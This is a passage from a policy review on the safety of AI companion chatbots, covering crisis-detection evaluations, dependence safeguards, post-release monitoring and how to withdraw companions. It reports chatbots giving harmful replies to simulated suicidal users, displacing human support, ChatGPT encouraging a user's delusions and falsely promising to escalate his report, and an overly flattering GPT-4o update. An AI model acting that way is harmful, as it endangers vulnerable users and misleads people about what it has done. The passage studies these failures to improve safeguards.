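This arrangement still requires the provider to store one of the most sensitive facts about a person. People may also agree to it too readily, since *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites an experiment in which people worried less about privacy when a chatbot seemed more human. If the system misread a line from Amira's short story as a confession, she could face a month of unwelcome questions and might stop telling it anything. She should be able to see the note and dispute it, but disputing it shouldn't automatically delete it while the risk may be real.

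Limiting a companion's memory can have side effects. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, quotes a user who kept reminding a forgetful character of their shared history. Some users would give up, but others might become more invested because they now have to maintain the relationship for both sides. Users could also avoid a memory limit by never closing a conversation, so the limit should count elapsed time as well as sessions.

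The two functions of memory need different tests. To test safety, one group of simulated users can disclose suicidal thoughts one evening and send an ambiguous message the next day. A second group can send the same message without the disclosure. The provider would then count how often the chatbot checked on the first group and how often it needlessly checked on the second. No test should withhold safety notes from real people in crisis. To test attachment, a human trial can switch on relational memory for half the participants and keep safety notes for everyone. It should last at least six months.

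### Crisis detection and referral

Crisis detection matters more once a person is dependent, because they may tell only the chatbot about a crisis. Detection doesn't prevent dependence, but it can lead to a referral that brings in another person. Two recent evaluations show how much products differ and why a provider can't test this safeguard on its own.

#### Eight chatbots at two stages of a crisis

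Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested the public versions of six products between May and July 2026. They used three characters on Character.AI, which brought the total to eight configurations. A language model played six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each person was played at two stages, having suicidal thoughts without a specific plan (ideation) and with one (planning). Each combination of configuration, person and stage ran ten times for 20 turns, giving 960 conversations. A second model, GPT-5.4, labelled the conversations for nine harmful behaviours, such as romanticising death or taking the place of professional care, and seven protective ones.

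| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours | Average number per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 15 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 17 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1 |

The companions behaved more harmfully as the danger grew. Replika averaged 6 harmful behaviours at the ideation stage and 18 at the planning stage, while GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3. The companions referred the user to help or gave crisis resources in 5% of ideation conversations and 18% of planning conversations, compared with 83% and 97% for the general-purpose assistants. Even the two safest products showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half their conversations.

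Recognising a crisis didn't ensure a safe response. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them. Its results also show that a general-purpose assistant isn't necessarily safer, so a regulator can't assume Product B will do better than Product A.

Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but Liao and colleagues don't report how often the automated judge labelled conversations correctly. Only four of the six agreed with the original definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most between the stages. The main result doesn't depend on that behaviour, since Replika would still average about 12 harmful behaviours at the planning stage without it. The simulated users lived in Singapore and sometimes wrote in Singlish, which some products may handle worse than others.

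#### Three generations of GPT

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users complained that newer models had lost their empathy. To test this claim, Keeman and Keeman ran each of their 14 scripted conversations five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through OpenAI's API.

| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
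| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. Crisis detection improved, but advice safety, meaning how well a model avoids harmful advice and leaves clinical matters to professionals, declined. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. Making a model better at detecting crises may therefore also make it more likely to act as a therapist, although the study can't show that one change caused the other.

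The score most relevant to dependence came from a conversation with a lonely retiree who was coming to rely on the AI. GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth turn, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10. A test of only a few turns would not have shown this difference.

The first author founded the company that runs the scoring tool, and no clinicians checked the scores. The simulated users' lines were also fixed in advance, so a bad reply could not make their condition worse. Still, the result is a reason not to judge warmth by complaints, because users may feel a loss that an empathy test doesn't detect.

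A release test should combine both designs. It should cover both stages of a crisis, score every turn, and report detection, advice and referral separately. It should also include conversations in which the user is sad but not in crisis, because otherwise a chatbot could pass by giving a helpline number to every sad user.

### Encouragement towards other people

Encouraging users to see other people is aimed at the last step, when the chatbot begins to replace those people. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it, along with prompts to reflect on one's use, but their Reddit data can't show whether anyone follows the advice. In the crisis-stage evaluation, general-purpose assistants encouraged human connection an average of 3.6 times per ideation conversation, compared with 0.7 times for companion chatbots.

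However, counting suggestions can mislead, because a chatbot that does well in a crisis can still present itself as a substitute for people. The judge also flagged GPT-5.5 an average of 2.5 times per ideation conversation for displacing human connection, slightly more often than any of Character.AI's characters.

"Talk to a friend" can be painful advice for somebody who has no friends, and "tell your parents" can be dangerous advice for a child whose parents are abusive. The chatbot should ask who is available before it suggests anyone, and if nobody is, it should be able to name a local group or service. To test this, a provider could randomly assign some users to receive such suggestions and ask both groups each day how many people they had interacted with, as Zhao and colleagues did. Evidence of success would be more contact with other people, such as phone calls, rather than more suggestions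 from the chatbot.

### Age checks

An age check keeps minors from starting a relationship with a companion. Character.AI banned users under 18 in October 2025 after lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and distress, as Keeman and Keeman note. There are good reasons to protect minors first, but an age check does nothing for adults, and age doesn't reliably predict who gets the worst replies. At the planning stage of the crisis evaluation, companions averaged 29 harmful behaviours with the 68-year-old widow, 18 with a 17-year-old boy and 16 with the 13-year-old girl.

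Campos-Castillo similarly says in The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026) that adults are most at risk during transitions that separate them from their usual support, such as retirement. Daniel's divorce and move would count too.

Age checks may deter adults who don't want to attach their identity to a romantic companion, and teenagers who are turned away may switch to an app with fewer safeguards. To test the checks, a provider can have teenagers try to get past them, with their parents' consent, and report how many succeed and how many adults are wrongly blocked. The provider should later ask the teenagers who were turned away what they used instead.

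### A graduated response

Most of these safeguards can do harm if a chatbot applies them to everyone. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding friction that fits a user's repeated behaviour. If someone keeps asking the chatbot to make their decisions, it might ask for their own view before giving any advice. If they have started to treat it as their only support, it might encourage them to look for other support. The table applies this idea to Daniel, with invented thresholds.

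| Response | Recurring pattern that triggers it | What the chatbot or provider does | What the provider stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of tone | Three personal decisions handed over in two weeks | Asks for his view, then offers several options | A count that expires |
| Suggestion of human support | Two kinds of warning sign, each on several days in a month | Asks about people he has mentioned | Types and dates of signs |
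| Human review | The pattern continues for another month, and he agrees | A trained reviewer reads selected passages and offers to talk | Those passages, until the review ends |

When Daniel begins to talk about his evenings in March, the chatbot's tone stays the same. In May he asks it to settle one personal question after another, and its tone changes. When he brings up the job offer, it asks what attracts him to the job and lists reasons for and against taking it, instead of sounding doubtful.

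In June he deletes and reinstalls the app twice, and writes on several evenings that he tells nobody else how he feels. The chatbot asks whether his sister knows about the job. By late July he has mentioned missing football for weeks and ignoring his sister's calls, so the chatbot offers him a conversation with a human reviewer. If he declines, the provider goes no further. The reviewer can suggest a counsellor or help him set a limit, but can't lock his account or phone his sister. A message about suicide would skip these steps and trigger the crisis response immediately.

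A provider that offers review must actually carry it out. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the chats of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had encouraged in delusions for nearly a month. When Brooks asked to report this, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. Yet according to Adler, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. A provider therefore needs staff as well as a detector. If one in 10,000 of Product B's weekly users accepted a 20-minute review, the work would take more than 330 full-time reviewers.

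The strongest objection is about privacy. To notice Daniel's pattern, the provider has to monitor everyone's intimate conversations for months. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could become surveillance, especially if a company keeps the signals as a profile or uses them to increase engagement. Dependent users are the customers least likely to cancel, so a list of them is commercially valuable. The provider should store counts instead of text wherever it can, delete them on schedule, and keep them away from its marketing and product teams.

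Adults are also entitled to relationships that other people find odd. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that calling a pattern overreliance can impose assumptions about how people should seek support, which matters most for those with few alternatives. An unnecessary intervention can also spoil a relationship that was helping. These are reasons to give some signs more weight than others. Daniel's affection is weak evidence of whether he wants to change, but deleting the app twice suggests that he does, and helping him carry out that decision respects his autonomy. For adults, the first two responses could be on by default with a way to turn them off, while human review should always require consent.

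A provider could test the scheme by randomly assigning users who reach the first threshold to get either the graduated response or the ordinary chatbot, with crisis help available to both groups. After six months, it would compare the two groups' dependence scores and their contact with other people. It would also need to check whether users had moved to another app or stopped writing the sentences that trigger a response. Interviews with people who were wrongly flagged would show how much the mistake had harmed them.

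## How to monitor, change and withdraw a released chatbot

Some harms will be too rare or too slow to appear in even a good trial. Providers and regulators therefore need post-market surveillance, which means systematically collecting evidence of harm after a product is on sale. They also need a plan for acting on that evidence, because withdrawing a companion chatbot can hurt the people who depend on it.

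### How drug regulators find unexpected harms

Drug regulators collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers about problems after taking a medicine. The reports don't have to include proof that the medicine caused the problem. One heart attack could be a coincidence, but many similar reports about the same medicine give the regulator a reason to investigate.

A count of reports means little without the number of people who used the product. Suppose a regulator receives 200 reports of severe distress about Product A, which has 2 million users, and 4,000 about Product B, which has 400 million. Product A has one report per 10,000 users, ten times the rate for Product B. Even these rates are rough, because most people who have a problem never report it.

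Regulators can partly get around this by comparing the kinds of complaint that each product attracts. They take the share of a product's reports that concern one problem and divide it by the same share for all other products. The result is the proportional reporting ratio. If 120 of 2,000 reports about Product A describe failed attempts to stop using it, compared with 400 of 20,000 reports about other chatbots, the ratio is

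(120 / 2,000) / (400 / 20,000) = 6% / 2% = 3.

A common rule of thumb is to treat a ratio of 2 or more as what specialists call a signal if it rests on at least three cases and passes a statistical test. A signal is only a reason to investigate, because news of a lawsuit, for example, could prompt a wave of similar reports. Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If Product A's maker raised the price and received 2,000 complaints about billing, the ratio would fall to 1.5, even though nobody had found it any easier to stop.

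Investigators then read the individual reports, look for other explanations and, if necessary, set up a study. Depending on what they find, the regulator can require a warning, restrict who may use the product or take it off the market.

### What a chatbot provider would collect

Doctors notice many of a drug's side effects, but a sister or a teacher may be the first to notice that someone depends on a chatbot. Anyone should therefore be able to file a report. Reports would still miss people who have nobody around to notice their dependence, so a provider also needs other evidence. The table gives one possible design.

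| Evidence | What it could reveal | Who sees it | Privacy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from users, relatives and clinicians | Rare, serious events | Provider's safety staff and the regulator | Relatives get no access to the user's chats |
| Records of use | Repeated deletion and reinstallation, use late at night | Safety staff, with only totals going to the regulator | Provider deletes individual records on schedule |
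| Sampled conversations | Replies that encourage dependence | Trained reviewers | Only from users who agree, with names removed |
| Questionnaires every three months | Loneliness, failed attempts to stop, time with other people | Independent researchers | Volunteers only, with answers stored apart from accounts |

These limits make the evidence less accurate. Suppose 5% of Product A's users are dependent. If 5% of dependent users and 10% of other users agree to share their conversations, dependent users would make up only 2.6% of the sample. The provider couldn't treat that as the true rate, but it could still detect a change over time if the bias stayed constant.

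Few organisations have much practice at monitoring, changing or withdrawing a released chatbot. Williams and Scurrell cite research finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

### Monitoring by age group

In October 2026, Williams and Scurrell proposed monitoring each age group against its own baseline, because an average for all users can hide harm to adolescents. Longer sessions might be harmless in adults but a sign of dependence in teenagers.

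Suppose 5% of Product B's users are teenagers, and 2% of users of every age regularly chat after midnight. An update raises the rate to 3% among teenagers and lowers it to 1.9% among everyone else. The overall rate falls to 1.96%, so the update looks like an improvement, even though 200,000 more teenagers now regularly chat after midnight.

Williams and Scurrell divide people into six age groups rather than just children and adults. They identify five traits that affect how a chatbot can harm someone, such as the ability to disengage and the likelihood that AI will replace human contact. Four of the five are a concern after 65, more than in any other age group.

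They would also escalate findings by severity. A single grave incident involving a vulnerable user would go to the provider and the regulator, while many minor ones might not. This rule works for a suicide attempt but could miss dependence, which builds up through events that each look minor. Williams and Scurrell partly address this by asking regulators to add up low-severity signals. A provider could adopt both rules, for example by reviewing every reported suicide attempt within a day and opening an investigation whenever a warning sign became 20% more common in any age group.

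Nobody has tested the scheme, and the five traits are hypotheses. Age can also be hard to separate from generation, since today's teenagers grew up with different technology from 40-year-olds. The provider would have to know or estimate every user's age, and rare harms are harder to detect in smaller groups.

### What happened when companions changed or disappeared

If monitoring shows that a companion is harmful, a regulator could order a recall, as Bernstein proposes. But losing a companion can cause separation distress, which the Kirk trials detected after only a month of short conversations. Knox and colleagues count vulnerability to a product's closure among the harmful traits of AI companions.

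#### Replika removes erotic roleplay

Replika's maker, Luka, responded to Italy's data protection order of 3 February 2023 by removing erotic roleplay worldwide without announcing the change. Characters that had been flirting with users now told them "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last, and moderators of Replika's Reddit forums posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

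De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day and positive posts from 24 to 60. The share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose fivefold, from 4 out of 3,072 to 63 out of 9,721. Negative posts did not become more common in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the earlier update probably caused the reaction.

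But Reddit posts can't show how many users suffered, and software may misclassify the posts. When the researchers checked 100 posts that a program had classified as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the character.

On 24 March, the company let users who had joined before February restore the old version. De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy in an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. About half, chosen at random, imagined an update that made their companion cold. They rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100 if the change was permanent, and at 39 if they could restore the old version. Among those who imagined an update that changed nothing, the same offer raised the score from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. People may predict their own grief poorly, so a trial of a real update would provide stronger evidence.

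Upgrades can also hurt users. In another imagined scenario, the companion became able to talk to thousands of people at once and was in love with more than 600 of them. Mourning averaged 40 points, compared with 14 when nothing changed. A provider that checks only whether an update improves the product could miss this harm.

#### Soulmate closes

In September 2023, users of the companion app Soulmate learned that they had about a week left with their characters, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) classifies the shutdown as one in which the company gave notice but no help with the transition.

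Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. Many prepared for the closure with their companions, and most coped by saving the companion's personality to recreate it on another platform. A few were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University. The study can't show how common serious distress was because its participants were volunteers and it had no comparison group.

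Scientific American reports that Banks got ethics approval within about 24 hours. If ethics boards approved a study design in advance, researchers could reach more people and use standard questionnaires the next time an app closes.

#### OpenAI retires GPT-4o twice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After protests from paying customers, it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to a new model.

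Do and colleagues cite an analysis of the #Keep4o campaign, in which users objected to losing both a tool and a companion they considered irreplaceable. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes research that treated the GPT-5 launch as a natural experiment, as De Freitas and colleagues had done with Replika, and also found that some users experienced the change as the loss of a relationship.

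On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This could still be hundreds of thousands of people, probably including many of those most attached to it. Their reaction would barely change a satisfaction score for all ChatGPT users.

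OpenAI kept the model available to developers. Under its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, business and education customers can now use selected older models for a limited time while they finish ongoing projects. Users who are emotionally attached to a model might benefit from a similar transition period, though nobody has tested this.

#### Doubao and Qwen end their companions

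China's new rules on emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026. That day, Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion characters, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move theirs to a sister app. The government had issued the rules in April, so both companies could have warned users months earlier.

Moving a character did not always help. In Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, one user said that the new app had advertisements and that its AI easily fell out of character. Another had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a character based on her ex-boyfriend and had become addicted. After the shutdown, she moved her data to the sister app and also paid to recreate the character on another platform. Her case suggests that users can remain dependent after a ban and turn to other services.

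### The disrupted companionship framework

Researchers measured these episodes differently, so the results can't show whether Soulmate's week of notice was better than Replika's lack of notice. In September 2026, Do and colleagues made a more systematic comparison of 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including closures, new models and limits on conversation. Fifteen happened at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons, 11 for commercial or organisational reasons, and 5 because of technical development, with one event counted twice.

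They then rated each event as high or low on four risk factors, using only facts a provider could have known before the change.

| Risk factor | High-risk events (of 30) | When an event counts as high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | 22 | Users lose something that sustained the relationship |
| Population vulnerability | 9 | The change directly affects children or people with health problems, for example |
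| Communication deficit | 20 | Users get no adequate explanation beforehand |
| Transition-support deficit | 22 | Users get no practical help, such as an export of their conversations |

To see how users reacted, they applied automated classifiers to 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments about 19 of the events. The data ran from 90 days before each event to 14 days after, and they used three unrelated forums to help account for wider trends. For an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts by about 12%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1% would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain enough that there may have been no increase.

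The kind of disruption mattered more. When users lost something that sustained the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose by 46% more than in other events. When they got no practical help, the odds of expressing loneliness rose by 49% more. Poor communication had no clear immediate effect, but expressions of depression increased over the following two weeks. Vulnerable groups showed no clear difference, possibly because few events involved them.

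These results are a reason for caution, but they don't establish what caused the differences. Nineteen events are few for separating the effects of four factors, and most were included partly because users had complained. Angry or grieving users may also post more after a change, and a classifier could mislabel "they killed her" as a sign of suicidal thinking. Grief-related language was also more positive after the events that disrupted relationships most, which is puzzling.

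### A withdrawal procedure

The table applies this evidence to a planned closure of Product A. The periods are illustrative.

| Step | What the provider does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Close to new users | Accepts no sign-ups from the first day | Untested, but nobody loses a companion |
| Give notice | Announces the reason and final date 90 days ahead | One experiment supports warning people before an interaction ends |
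| Support users at risk | Offers trained human help before, during and after the closure | No trial |
| Let users choose when to end | Offers a goodbye on any date before the deadline | Users' own accounts on Reddit |
| Export conversations | Provides a readable copy | Untested alone, though practical help in general went with less loneliness |
| Reduce use gradually | Stops unprompted messages, then shortens daily access | No trial |
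| Follow up | Surveys volunteers for six months | Would show whether the other steps had worked |

Stopping new sign-ups is the easiest step to justify. If 5,000 new users a month would become dependent on Product A, accepting sign-ups during a 90-day closure could mean that the closure later hurts as many as 15,000 more people.

Do and colleagues describe an experiment in which warning participants before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially among those who were more attached. The experiment can't show whether 90 days' notice is better than 30.

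The provider should also say clearly whether the decision is final. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, read about 800 posts from Reddit communities for chatbot users. People who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to repair their companion. One user described being "addicted" to a painful cycle of restoring a companion from old conversations and losing her again. People who ended the relationship themselves tended to find more closure, but they may already have been readier to leave.

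This seems to conflict with the Replika experiment, in which an option to go back reduced expected mourning, but the two findings are consistent if the option is real and lasting. Restoring a companion for six months and then removing it again, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, may give users time to adjust or teach them that protest will bring it back.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend letting users export readable copies of their conversations because these could help them make sense of the loss of a chatbot, but users can also load the copies into another chatbot. The provider could still give people their conversations, since they may contain years of memories, but not a ready-made personality file.

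A provider that gradually makes its chatbot less affectionate could increase users' attachment, because the chatbot might pass through the moderate warmth that produced the most attachment in the Kirk trials. Gradually reducing the time available would be safer. Character.AI did this with users under 18 in 2025, limiting them to two hours of open-ended chat a day before ending it altogether. Some users still called the ban "absolute hell", and nobody has compared this phased withdrawal with an immediate cut-off.

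#### When the danger is acute

Ninety days is too long to spend closing a chatbot whose replies encourage suicide. If the defect contributed to 20 deaths a year among Product A's users, it would contribute to about five during a 90-day closure. An abrupt closure may also endanger some users, but nobody knows how many.

The provider should remove the dangerous behaviour within hours and try to keep the rest of the service running. The quickest way may be to restore the last version that passed its safety tests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o within days, and users kept access to the model. If no safe version exists, the provider should stop the conversations at once but leave past chats readable and show a staffed support line on the same screen. The provider should announce the change itself, because users may take a refusal from the character as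 a personal rejection, as many did with Replika.

Product C needs little of this. The shop can switch off its bot overnight, as long as customers can still find their parcels.

### If the provider runs out of money

A failing company may be unable to pay for a careful closure. Moxie was a companion robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. Its maker, Embodied, shut down after a funding round collapsed. The company warned families in advance and released OpenMoxie, a project intended to preserve the robot's basic functions without the company's servers. Do and colleagues cite research that found the closure still placed a substantial emotional and technical burden on families.

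A regulator could require companion providers to set aside money for a closure before they release the product. An independent trustee could hold the money so that creditors couldn't claim it. If Product A costs $1 per user per month to run, running it for 90 days would cost $6 million, or 30% of one month's revenue at $10 per user. A start-up with 5,000 users would need only $15,000 on the same assumptions, though the support line would add to this.

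If a companion app's owner goes bankrupt, the buyer could acquire intimate records and control of characters that people love, then change the characters or charge more to talk to them. The release standard could require a new owner to get each user's consent before using old conversations, and to repeat the behavioural tests before changing the characters. Users who refused would get a copy of their chats and the same 90 days to say goodbye.
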